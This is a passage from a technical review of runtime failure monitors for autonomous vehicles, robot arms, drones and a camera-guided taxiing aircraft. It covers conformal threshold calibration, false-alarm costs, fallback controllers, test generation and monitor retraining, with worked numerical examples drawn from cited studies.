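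The next successful run brings the total to 200. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new run is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It raises a false alarm only if its rank is above 190, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. Since each run contributes just one number, the similarity of neighbouring frames within a run does not affect this probability.

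The rounding matters when there are few runs. With 10 runs and a target of 10%, the formula selects the highest score. Using the second-highest score instead would give an average false alarm rate of 2/11, or 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a quantile without this correction, so it describes its false alarm level as approximate. With 10 runs and a target of 5%, the formula selects the 11th score, which does not exist. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs, and a 1% target at least 99.

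The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets engineers might have collected. With 199 runs, the true false alarm rate for a particular threshold will usually be between roughly 2% and 8%. With 10 runs and a 10% target, the true rate has an 11% chance of exceeding 20%.

Limiting false alarms does not limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm meets every false alarm target. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) limits missed failures instead, by calibrating a driver warning system and a robot-grasping monitor on unsafe situations. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee from N recorded failures is 1/(N + 1), so 25 failures can support a limit of about 3.8%. The method needs recordings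 of failures and does not limit false alarms. A threshold can satisfy both limits only if the scores separate safe runs from failing ones well enough.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A robot's scores often start low and rise as it approaches the difficult part of a task. A constant threshold high enough for that part is too lenient at the start. A conformal band instead follows the usual course of the scores. Engineers divide the successful runs into two groups. They calculate the mean score at each moment from one group, then find the largest amount by which each run in the other group exceeds that mean. The threshold at each moment is the mean plus a high quantile of these deviations. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a variant in which the width of the band also changes over time.

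Suppose the mean score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over a task and the chosen deviation is 0.1. The threshold then rises from 0.3 to 0.7. A score of 0.5 early in the task would raise an alarm, but it would not under a constant threshold of 0.7.

Römer and colleagues also tried a simpler threshold, calculated separately for each moment from the mean and spread. It does not guarantee a limit on false alarms, because a long run has many chances to exceed it. The table gives FIPER's averages over five tasks and targets from 1% to 10%.

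| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Average alarm, as a share of the time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Conformal, band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The conformal thresholds cut false alarms by more than half, but they caught fewer failures and raised alarms later. They still missed their targets, partly because most test attempts involved changed objects or positions, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated the novelty detector on the same runs. A detector tends to give lower scores to runs it has trained on, so the threshold may be too low for new runs.

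A band also needs elapsed time to correspond to a similar stage of the task in every run. Folding a cloth looks much the same three minutes into each attempt, but a car could be anywhere three minutes into a journey. Römer and colleagues found that thresholds tied to elapsed time raised more false alarms when a robot could do parts of a task in a different order.

### When conditions shift

Conformal guarantees no longer hold once conditions differ from those in the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior among the causes of such differences. One remedy is to calibrate on a wider range of conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with extra objects, clutter and reworded instructions to the calibration set of the robot monitor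 SAFE.

The change in calibration raised the F1 score only slightly, by 0.004 to 0.04 across four combinations of policy and setting. On a real robot running π0, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.45, but raising an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because so many attempts failed. Calibrating on altered scenes restores the guarantee only if the alterations match what the robot later encounters.

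Another remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, update it after every successful run:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (a − ε)

Here a is 1 if the run had a false alarm and 0 if it did not. With a target ε of 10% and a step size η of 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without one lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one successful run in ten has a false alarm. After N successes, the overall false alarm rate is guaranteed to lie within 21/N of the target, however the surroundings change. That margin is about two percentage points after 1,000 successes, but 42 after 50, which is too wide to be useful.

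In simulation, the false alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9%. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, and the rate rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together. It was important to update the threshold only after successful runs. When Jadhav and colleagues also updated it after failed runs, correct alarms pushed it up, and the share of failures caught by the end of the run fell from 94% to 29%.

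The method requires someone to record whether each run succeeded, which is impossible if an alarm has stopped the robot. A monitor could adapt to recent scores alone, as *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) proposes for sensor signals. For a car, the danger is that the threshold would rise as fog slowly thickened.

Moving the threshold cannot help if the scores no longer distinguish failures from successes. Jadhav and colleagues tested a monitor on real robot arms after a change of task or policy. The unchanged monitor had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing. Retraining its last layer on new outcomes raised the AUROC to 0.66.

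### False alarms per hour

A false alarm rate of 1% per three-second window means 12 false alarms an hour, because an hour contains 1,200 windows. Suppose a car would fail once in 1,000 hours and the predictor catches 77% of failures. In 1,000 hours, it raises on average 0.77 correct alarms and 12,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 15,600 is correct.

At the 5% setting, SelfOracle caught 77% of failures, but its measured false-alarm rate of 4.6% means 55 false alarms an hour, and about one alarm in 72,000 would be correct. At the 1% setting, it would raise 2.4 false alarms an hour and about one alarm in 4,300 would be correct, but it would miss 44% of failures.

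To find a tolerable rate, start from the share of alarms that should be correct. If the system fails F times an hour, the predictor's recall is r and the desired share is P, the predictor can afford

r × F × (1 − P) / P

false alarms an hour. The table applies this to the same car, with a recall of 77%.

| False alarms | False alarm rate per window | Correct alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 an hour | 1 in 100 | 1 in 15,600 |
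| 1 an hour | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 in 10 hours | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 131 |
| 1 in 144 hours | 1 in 173,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,300 hours | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 2 |

If passengers would accept one unnecessary stop in ten hours, the false alarm rate has to be 120 times lower than 1%. Raising SelfOracle's threshold was not a practical way to reach that rate, since Stocco and colleagues found that its recall fell close to zero at targets below 1%. The ensembles that Grewal and colleagues tested lost much less recall at strict thresholds, but only in one simulator. Their usual target of 0.1% would still mean 1.2 false alarms an hour if each window lasted three seconds.

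Rates this low are also hard to verify. By the rule of three from the first section, we need about 30 hours of safe driving without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a predictor raises fewer than one in ten hours. For a rate of one in 1,300 hours, we need about 3,900 hours. Conformal prediction also needs at least 999 safe drives for calibration to guarantee a false alarm in at most one of every 1,000 one-hour drives. Research datasets are much smaller. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 50 minutes of test driving, which is too little to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour. It compares monitors at 0.5 to 2 false alarms a minute.

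### Counting repeated alarms

An odd scene usually lasts longer than one window, so false alarms come in clusters. If each cluster lasts five windows, 12 false alarms an hour amount to 2.4 separate events an hour, and about one event in 3,100 is a real warning. Counting events is a fairer measure of the predictor, but it leaves out how long each alarm lasts.

In evaluating SelfOracle, Stocco and colleagues did not count repeated false alarms, because they assumed the first one had already started a response. In darkness and bad weather, they counted 8,649 safe windows for the variational autoencoder at the 5% setting and 16,242 for a monitor that raised no alarms on the same drives. If the 7,593 windows missing from the autoencoder's count were all repeated false alarms, its alarm was on in 53% of safe windows, although the published false alarm rate is 11.9%.

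Those windows cover about 13.5 hours and contain 1,027 separate false alarms, or roughly 76 an hour, each lasting 25 seconds. If the car stops at the first alarm, the number of false alarms matters most. If the alarm is only a warning light, the driver would see it on for half of the journey in bad weather and would probably learn to ignore it.

### What a false alarm costs

A low share of correct alarms is acceptable if the response is cheap and the failure is very expensive. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, L the loss that the response would then avoid, and c the cost of responding unnecessarily. Responding is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

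p > c / (c + L)

If one alarm in 15,600 is correct, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the loss avoided by a correct one is at least about 15,600 times the loss caused by a false one. Easing off the accelerator for a few seconds might be worthwhile where a serious crash is possible. An emergency stop on a busy road probably would not be, since the stop can itself cause a crash. A car can therefore use a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping.

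Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated the break-even point for a simulated robot arm that resets and starts again after an alarm. If p is now the share of attempts that fail and d the share of failures the monitor catches, the highest affordable false alarm rate is

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × (cost saved by stopping a failing attempt early) / (cost of an unnecessary reset)

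The analysis gives a reset a penalty of 1 and a typical successful attempt a penalty of 0.1. In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed. A simple monitor tracked the time since the arm's last noticeable movement and caught 87.9% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping there saved 87 steps, which reduced the penalty by about 0.09. An unnecessary reset added about 1.24, including the new attempt. The ratio of failed to successful attempts was 0.159, so the break-even false-alarm rate is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24, or about 1% of successful attempts.

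Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the monitor's threshold for a target false alarm rate of 5%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Resetting at every alarm therefore had a higher cost than ignoring the monitor. Even with a perfect detector that recognised each failure at the first step, resetting would have had a lower cost only if false alarms occurred in less than about 3% of successful attempts. A monitor modelled on SAFE had a false alarm rate of 26.5% at the same 5% target. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the test.

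When the robot responded to an alarm by lifting its arm and trying again instead of resetting, the overhead of using the monitors fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, no monitor became clearly better than ignoring the alarms in the two main tests.

All the failures in these simulations were attempts that ran out of time, so a missed failure only wasted time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent that damage, the break-even rate in the example would rise from 1% to about 11%. The same monitor would then be worth using, with the same threshold and the same false alarms.

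## What happens after an alarm

An alarm prevents a failure only if the system can still act to avoid the failure. The fastest response is a fallback, a safe action such as stopping, handing over to a person or switching to a simpler controller. Developers can also turn the recorded situation into new tests, or use it to retrain the monitor and repair the system, but this mostly protects later runs.

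### Switching to a simpler controller

Many fallbacks follow the Simplex architecture, which its designers described in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while it runs. A complex controller, such as a neural network, controls the system most of the time, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor checks the system's state, and a switch gives control to the simple controller when the state gets too close to a limit.

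The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs 20² / (2 × 6), or about 33 metres, to stop. If the check and the brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres first. The switch must therefore act when the obstacle is at least about 43 metres away. If it acts at 40 metres, the car hits the obstacle even though the simple controller works as designed.

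Engineers can prove a rule like this one correct, given assumptions about the brakes and the road. A failure predictor has no such proof, but it may warn of situations that no rule covers. It seems sensible to use both, with the predictor's alarm triggering a mild response such as slowing down, and the physical rule as a backstop if the predictor misses the danger. Slowing down also makes the rule easier to satisfy, since the car in the example needs only 26 metres at 15 metres per second.

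### The time budget

Detection, decision and manoeuvre must all fit between the first sign of trouble and the failure. Smoothing and slow computation delay the alarm, which shortens the lead time left for the decision and the manoeuvre.

Suppose a car travels at a constant speed v towards the point where it would leave the road, and the alarm sounds L seconds before it would get there. It has vL metres left, and braking at a rate a takes v² / (2a) metres. The longest delay it can afford before braking is therefore

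delay = L − v / (2a)

The table applies this to a lead time of three seconds.

| Speed | Dry road, braking at 6 m/s² | Slippery road, braking at 3 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 mph | 1.9 s | 0.8 s |
| 45 mph | 1.3 s | Too late to stop |
| 60 mph | 0.8 s | Too late to stop |

Stocco and Tonella, in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, consider three seconds of warning enough for most failures of a simulated car at 30 miles per hour. The delays in the table support this, as long as a computer applies the brakes. But Sharifi and colleagues took three seconds as the minimum a person needs to take over, which is longer than any delay in the table. A handover therefore needs either an earlier warning or a car that slows down while it waits for the driver. Many of these predictors raise most of their alarms in rain and snow,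 where the brakes also work least well.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a freeway lane obstructs the traffic behind it, and a car should not stop on a railway crossing either. An airplane cannot stop in the air, and a drone that hovers while it waits for help drains its battery.

Stocco and Tonella leave open whether a car should slow down, brake or park in the nearest safe place, since the best choice depends on the scene. Existing emergency braking systems warn the driver first and brake automatically only if the driver does not react. A failure predictor could follow the same order, but each step uses up part of the lead time.

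The fallback must also work in the conditions that caused the alarm. If snow has hidden the lane markings from a steering network, a second controller that pulls over using the same camera may steer just as badly. A controller that brakes in a straight line doesn't need the markings, but the car may leave the road on a bend.

### Predicting the consequences of a command

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a monitor for rejecting commands that are safe at the moment but will make the mission fail. In their simulated drives, a car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. The researchers corrupted the high-level commands so that the car skipped a checkpoint, headed for a restricted area or used up its budget, faults that can ruin a mission without causing a collision.

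Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It rejects the command if any of them would bring the car too close to another vehicle or the road edge, or would make the mission impossible. Suppose the car has fuel for 10 kilometres and needs 8 to pass its last checkpoint and reach the goal. The monitor rejects a 3-kilometre detour, even if it is safe at every moment, because the trip would then take 11 kilometres. When a command is rejected, the car switches to a fallback that follows the lane and slows down.

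The table compares four of the set-ups, each in 108 drives with faults.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Faults detected | Entered a restricted area | Fallbacks per drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Checks mission rules in the present only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Simplex, for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Predicts driving safety and the mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

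The monitor that checked only the present state detected 41% of the faults and intervened 30 times per drive, but the car completed no more missions than without it. Tsai and Hariri explain that the interventions often came too late to help much. When the monitor predicted one step ahead, it detected 97% of upcoming mission failures, but the car completed only 52% of its missions. With four steps, it detected 86% and the car completed 72%, with about a third as many fallbacks. Predicting six or eight steps ahead brought almost no further improvement.

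Success also depended on recovery. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 drives that failed despite the predictive monitor, and the fallback had been active in all of them. In 24, the failure involved basic driving safety, which the fallback was supposed to protect, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback was the main weakness and that future systems need to be able to plan a new route. That is plausible, but the fallback was active about five times in an average drive, so its presence in every failed drive is weak evidence that it caused the failures. In 9 of the 30 drives, the monitor had also detected the fault late or not at all.

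The test favoured the monitor because the researchers injected only faults involving checkpoints, restricted areas and the fuel budget, the three things its mission rules covered. The monitor would have let through a command that spoiled the trip in some other way. It is also hard to tell how often the monitor rejects good commands. With four steps, it rejected 8% of them in drives without faults, but the completion rates for those drives are all multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been only six drives per setting.

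The result does not seem to depend on which planner issues the commands. With a neural network in place of the rule-based planner, the system completed 28% of missions without a monitor and 75% with the predictive monitor, in 36 drives per condition.

### Dirt on an aircraft's camera

A NASA project shows how tests before release can supply the rules for a switch. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu studied an aircraft that taxis by camera, with a neural network in the same role as TinyTaxiNet. A tool called SYSAI runs the system in a flight simulator before use, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. A second tool, R2U2, checks rules and operates the switch while the aircraft taxis.

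In one analysis, SYSAI placed a simulated piece of dirt at different points on the camera lens. In most places the dirt did no harm, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could make the system fail. R2U2 therefore compares the position of the dirt with SYSAI's map of the risky regions, because a monitor that stopped the aircraft whenever it detected a spot would raise many needless alarms.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a later version of the project with a second network. The first network performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain places. The second is less accurate but also less sensitive to dirt, so the switch selects it when dirt appears in those places. If neither network is suitable, a fallback takes over. In earlier work, He and colleagues suggested several fallbacks,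 from dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

The rules consider how long a condition lasts as well as single values, so that a brief glitch does not cause a switch. One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10 degrees away from the centreline for more than ten seconds. Another requires its speed to stay below 5 metres per second. At that speed and angle, the aircraft drifts sideways by about 0.87 metres per second, or nearly 9 metres in ten seconds. The safety limit in several of the analyses was 40 feet, about 12 metres. An aircraft already 4 metres off the line and drifting outwards could pass the limit before this alarm sounded, so other rules have to cover that case.

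One of He and Schumann's rules is closer to prediction. The second network becomes inaccurate when the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline. If that network is active and the aircraft is on the left but drifting right, the switch changes to the first network before the aircraft reaches the inaccurate region. However, the rule relies on the active network's estimate of the position, so a wrong estimate could delay or prevent the change. He and Schumann add satellite positioning as another source, but they do not treat its readings as verified.

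Switching controllers may change the steering suddenly and damage the aircraft, so the design can phase in the new controller. The design also limits how often control may pass back and forth between the same two components.

Some risks can be handled simply by limiting when the system runs. The network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m., and after 2 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway and caused errors. R2U2 therefore allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., although that window seems to end late, since the errors began after 2 p.m.

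He and Schumann report detailed analyses of the networks, but not how many failures the switch prevented. They leave predicting a decline in a network's performance to future work.

### What standards ask of a monitor

He and Schumann based their switch on ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft with functions that engineers cannot fully verify. The standard requires a separately certified monitor, made of conventional software, to check the untrusted output of such a function throughout the flight. It also requires a trusted fallback to be ready.

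European guidance from 2021, which He and Schumann summarise, is less specific. Under it, developers decide whether they have enough evidence about the model's training and its ability to explain its outputs. If they don't, they have to reduce the remaining risk in another way, such as with a runtime monitor. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal to 10 November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the specifications to the rules for each branch of aviation.

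For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a sensor or a network reaches its limits. It calls for manufacturers to keep looking for such hazards after release, and a monitor in the car can help them do this.

### Rebuilding a drone flight

The log of a difficult drone flight records where the drone flew, but not necessarily the exact size and position of the obstacles in its way. Surrealist, the test generator in MazraehKhatiri's thesis, reconstructs the scene by trial and error. It places an obstacle in a simulator, flies the same mission and compares the simulated path with the recorded one. It then moves, resizes or rotates the obstacle and keeps any change that brings the two paths closer. It takes larger steps while changes in one direction keep improving the match, and smaller steps when they stop improving it.

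The comparison uses dynamic time warping, which pairs up the points of two paths and adds the distances between them. One point may pair with several others, so a difference in speed alone adds nothing to the total. If the recorded drone passes positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres and the simulated one passes 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, the total is zero.

For the test, a real drone flew around a 12-metre cargo container in an otherwise empty car park. Surrealist searched ten times from each of two starting guesses. The average distance between the simulated and real flights fell from 383.5 to 63.2 with the worse guess and from 116.1 to 59.1 with the better one. Two simulated flights with identical settings differ by about 58.5, so there was little left to improve.

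The rebuilt obstacles differed from one search to the next, even though the paths were nearly the same. Surrealist therefore reproduces a drone's path reliably, but the obstacles it generates may not match the real ones. The distance measure can also miss a pause. In the example above, the simulated drone lingers at 1 metre and the score is still perfect. This could matter for flights flagged by the thesis's own monitor, Superialist, because it works by detecting hesitation.

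### Searching for harder flights

In its second phase, Surrealist changes a safe scene until the drone gets into trouble. If S is the smallest sum of distances to all obstacles at any point on the path, and M is the drone's smallest distance to any single obstacle, the search tries to maximise

score = −(S + 2M)

Suppose S is 10 metres and M is 4, so the score is −18. If moving an obstacle reduces them to 7 and 3, the score rises to −13 and Surrealist keeps the change. The double weight on M favours close passes over scenes that are only crowded.

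The experiment in this phase started from a separate scene created in the simulator, not from the rebuilt car-park flight, although the thesis presents the phase as a continuation of the first. In this scene, the drone safely passed one building-sized obstacle. Surrealist added a second obstacle and searched for the worst place to put it. After an average of 37 trials, it found positions where the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. The drone hesitated between the obstacles and took a different path each time.

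Rebuilding a flight and searching for harder scenes both happen when the drone is not in the air. Rebuilding a flight from the worse starting guess took about 75 trials of 153 seconds each, or just over three hours if the trials ran one after another. Each trial ran several simulations in parallel. The search took about four hours.

The robotics company ANYbotics used the same method on ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot. On one set of generated tests, an experimental navigation algorithm completed 40.3% of its missions, and an improved algorithm completed 71.2%. The company then made the tests a required step before each release. Moving one test suite to a simulator that runs many robots at once cut its running time from over four hours to under ten minutes. This is good evidence that the tests are useful to developers, but weaker evidence about learning from alarms, because engineers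 wrote the starting scenes by hand and people improved the algorithm.

### Testing from near misses

Naziri and Stocco's test generator for cars, Foresee, does not need to reconstruct the scene because it starts from simulated drives, which record every vehicle's position. It identifies vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car under test and pedestrians that came within 50 metres, then checks whether their paths crossed the car's. If a path did not cross, Foresee slightly varies the car's speed and rate of turning to check whether the car would then have come within 2 metres of that vehicle or pedestrian.

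Foresee ranks these moments by risk, cuts out a 6- or 10-second scene around each of the riskiest, and runs four altered versions of each scene. Using up to four 10-second scenes per drive produced 1,811 short tests of two driving networks, InterFuser and Transfuser. On average over three repetitions, the tests resulted in 122 collisions, 94 with InterFuser and 28 with Transfuser.

Naziri and Stocco also started a scene at every second of InterFuser's drives to estimate how many collisions there were to find. This produced 233 collisions in 66.5 hours of simulation, or 3.5 an hour. Foresee found 40% as many in 6.4 hours, or 14.6 an hour.

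The ranking helped much less with Transfuser. Choosing moments at random produced 21 collisions, not far below Foresee's 28. Choosing moments when another road user was close produced 34, although it used more than twice as many scenes. How much a forecast helps in choosing tests therefore depends on the system under test.

Some of the collisions may not be the car's fault. One of Foresee's two alterations gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle from the simulator's full range, which could make it swerve into the car. Naziri and Stocco keep the number of vehicles unchanged and check that a replacement vehicle fits into the gap, but they count every collision no matter who caused it. Side collisions were the most common. A developer would have to work out which collisions a good driver could have avoided.

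In tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software, the car swerved sharply when another vehicle moved into its lane, then began to weave from side to side. The weaving sometimes grew until the car left its lane and hit a wall or a pole. These tests revealed a specific weakness in Apollo's planning and steering that engineers can work on.

A 10-second scene took about 30 seconds to simulate, so four versions took about two minutes. A fleet operator could test a flagged scene the same day, but someone would first have to rebuild it in a simulator, with all its traffic.

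### Retraining the monitor

A monitor is easier to update than the network it checks. To retrain a steering network on new images, developers need the correct steering angle for each image, which nobody recorded. SelfOracle's autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, so developers can retrain it on the new images without labels.

To reduce SelfOracle's false alarms, Stocco and Tonella compare the monitor's score with how well the car is driving at that moment.

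| | Car drives well | Car drives badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score above the threshold | Likely false alarm | Likely correct alarm |
| Score below the threshold | Likely correct silence | Likely missed danger |

The researchers measured driving quality by the car's distance from the ideal line, with a limit of 1.5 metres on two tracks and 0.5 metres on a narrower one. They also measured it by the steering network's uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout. Developers can use the likely false alarms to identify familiar scenes that the monitor has not yet learned.

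Weighted retraining gives an image more weight in the training loss the worse the autoencoder rebuilt it. If two images have errors of 0.02 and 0.08, the second accounts for 80% of the total loss in ordinary training. Multiplying each error by itself as the weight changes the contributions to 0.0004 and 0.0064, so the second image accounts for 94%. Retraining therefore concentrates on the images that caused false alarms. An older method by the same researchers, rebalancing, repeats these images in the training set and discards some of the others.

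The table shows averages over three Udacity simulator tracks for the configuration Stocco and Tonella consider best, which uses a larger autoencoder than SelfOracle's original. Where there are two figures, the first is for images selected by uncertainty and the second for images selected by distance.

| | Before retraining | After rebalancing | After weighted retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
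| Frames with a likely false alarm | 149 | 14 or 9 | 11 or 3 |
| Recall, 3 seconds ahead | 73% | 90% | 91% |
| Precision, 3 seconds ahead | 70% | 88% or 90% | 90% |

Both methods removed most of the false alarms, with little difference between them. Weighting has the practical advantages that the training set does not grow and the monitor retains more of what it had learned.

The reason recall rose is less clear. Stocco and Tonella kept the old threshold, so the retrained autoencoders must have reconstructed rainy images less accurately than before. Up to 50 further rounds of training on sunny images may have made the autoencoders more specialised. If so, part of the gain would have come from longer training, whatever weights were used.

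The experiment also posed an easier problem than updating a monitor as driving conditions change. The false alarms occurred in sunshine, on tracks from the autoencoder's training data, and every failure occurred in rain, so the retrained monitor never had to distinguish new weather that the car could handle from similar weather that it could not.

### Repairing the driving network

If a car keeps failing in new conditions, Stocco and Tonella recommend taking the system out of service so that developers can retrain and test it offline. The main obstacle is then that the new images lack correct steering angles, and a person can seldom tell the right angle from a single image. The researchers suggest that someone could drive through a simulated copy of the scene, or that developers could reuse the angle from the most similar training image. Reusing an angle takes little effort, but it is least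 reliable for images that resemble nothing in the training set, which are the ones a novelty detector flags.

A repair to a neural network is also hard to confine to one situation. Each weight contributes to the output for many images, so changing the weights to correct steering on wet bends can alter steering on dry ones.

### The risks of a hasty patch

A patch can improve one measure and make another worse. On one of Stocco and Tonella's tracks, rebalancing a small autoencoder cut likely false alarms from 124 frames to 69 but also lowered its recall from 61% to 42%. A developer who checked only the false alarms would have released a monitor that missed many more failures. With a different training loss, rebalancing raised likely false alarms on that track from 91 to 114.

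Revalidation takes time even for a single scene. An unrepaired drone that crashes in 25% of runs, as in Surrealist's hardest scenes, has about a 24% chance of completing five runs without a crash. After a patch, it would need 11 crash-free runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate had fallen below 25%.

Checking for new faults elsewhere takes much longer. Suppose a car meets a difficult scene once in 10,000 miles and crashes there a quarter of the time. If it never crashes otherwise, it crashes once in 40,000 miles. A patch that prevents these crashes but causes others at the same rate makes the car no safer overall. By the rule of three, developers need about 120,000 miles without a crash to rule this out with 95% confidence. At 30 miles per hour, that is 4,000 hours of driving, or 40 hours on 100 simulators running at normal speed. Tests aimed at known weaknesses are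 much faster, but they can miss new kinds of fault.

A monitor that keeps learning can also come to classify dangerous scenes as normal. Suppose a car gets through a foggy bend safely 499 times out of 500, and the monitor raises an alarm every time. Stocco and Tonella's method would label the 499 safe passes as likely false alarms. After retraining, the monitor may raise no alarm on any of the 500 passes, including the one that ends in a crash. The method goes wrong by judging a scene's risk from the outcome of a single pass. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge this danger, but it did not arise in their experiments, where the monitors still caught most failures after retraining.

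As a safeguard, developers could archive recordings from before known failures and reject any retrained monitor that no longer raises an alarm on them. Stocco and Tonella suggest archiving older data for a related purpose, so that the monitor doesn't forget familiar conditions. An archive of failures would not help with a new kind of failure, such as the first crash in fog, so people should review new conditions before a monitor is retrained to treat them as normal.

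### How much of the loop exists

In PRECRIME's planned loop, an alarm leads to new tests, a validated patch and a release. Researchers have built versions of most of these steps but have tried them only separately.

| Work | While the system runs | Before or afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tsai and Hariri | Predict consequences, reject commands, fall back | – |
| He and Schumann | Check rules, switch networks or fall back | Map the conditions in which each network fails |
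| MazraehKhatiri | Warn of hesitant flight | Rebuild a flight, search for harder scenes |
| Naziri and Stocco | – | Find near misses, run altered versions |
| Stocco and Tonella | Score the images and the driving | Select images, retrain the monitor |

Of the responses to an alarm, the fallback is the most complete. In Tsai and Hariri's simulations, a warning changed what the car did next, and the car completed more missions as a result. Automatic test generation also works, but the tests in these experiments were not generated from a monitor's alarms in the field. The only automatic repair in the table is to the monitor in Stocco and Tonella's system.

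MazraehKhatiri's thesis comes closest to joining the steps. It includes a monitor, a way to rebuild flights and a search for harder ones, all for the same drone software. In its overall design, the monitor passes flagged flights to the test generator, but the thesis leaves building that connection to future work. At the speeds in its experiments, getting from a flagged flight to a set of harder tests would take about seven hours. Engineers could have the tests by the next morning, but they would still have to write and validate the patch themselves.

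## How failure predictors are evaluated

Researchers usually test failure predictors on recordings in which they know when each failure happened. They still have to decide which alarms count as warnings, because an alarm one second before a crash may be too late to help and one a minute before may be a coincidence.

### Cutting a recording into windows

In the SelfOracle experiments, Stocco and colleagues set aside the last 50 frames before each failure as a reaction period, the time a car would need to respond. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came in the anomalous window, the 30 frames before the reaction period. They divided earlier driving into normal windows of 30 frames, where any alarm was false. After a failure, they ignored 60 frames while the car got back on the road.

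Suppose a camera takes 10 frames a second and the car crashes 30 seconds into the drive.

| Time | Label | An alarm here counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–22 s | Seven normal windows | False |
| 22–25 s | Anomalous window | Correct |
| 25–30 s | Reaction period | Nothing |
| 30–36 s | Recovery period | Nothing |

If a car crashes at 30 seconds and the only alarm comes at 26 seconds, the crash counts as missed, even though the car had four seconds left. An alarm at 21 seconds counts as false, even though the crash followed nine seconds later.

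These choices can change the results a great deal. Suppose an invented test has three crashes and four brief alarms. One alarm comes 9 seconds before the first crash, one 6 seconds before the second, one 3 seconds before the third, and one on a drive with no crash.

| Reaction period | Window in which an alarm is correct | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | 3 s | 33% | 33% |
| 2 s | 3 s | 33% | 25% |
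| 2 s | 8 s | 100% | 75% |

The predictor and its alarms are the same in every row, so it is risky to compare recall between papers. SelfOracle's original 77% covers only alarms more than four seconds before a failure, whereas Grewal and colleagues looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before.

The windows also determine which failures are counted. With SelfOracle's settings, a second crash gets its own anomalous window only if it comes more than 140 frames (about 12 to 14 seconds) after the first. The dataset contains 765 crashes and departures from the road, but the results for most monitors cover only 526. Most of the other 239 probably came soon after another failure. If so, the published recall leaves out many stretches where the car failed repeatedly.

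### How a clock can appear to predict failure

Researchers who test monitors for robot arms often do not know when an attempt went wrong, so they count an alarm at any step as correct if the attempt eventually fails. Attempts usually stop as soon as the robot succeeds and otherwise run to the time limit, which gives a monitor more time to raise an alarm in a failed attempt.

In *EgoOddball*, published in November 2026, Li and colleagues measured this effect with a clock that has no sensors and whose score is the number of steps since the attempt began. They applied the same smoothing, calibration and threshold to this score as to the score of the monitor under test.

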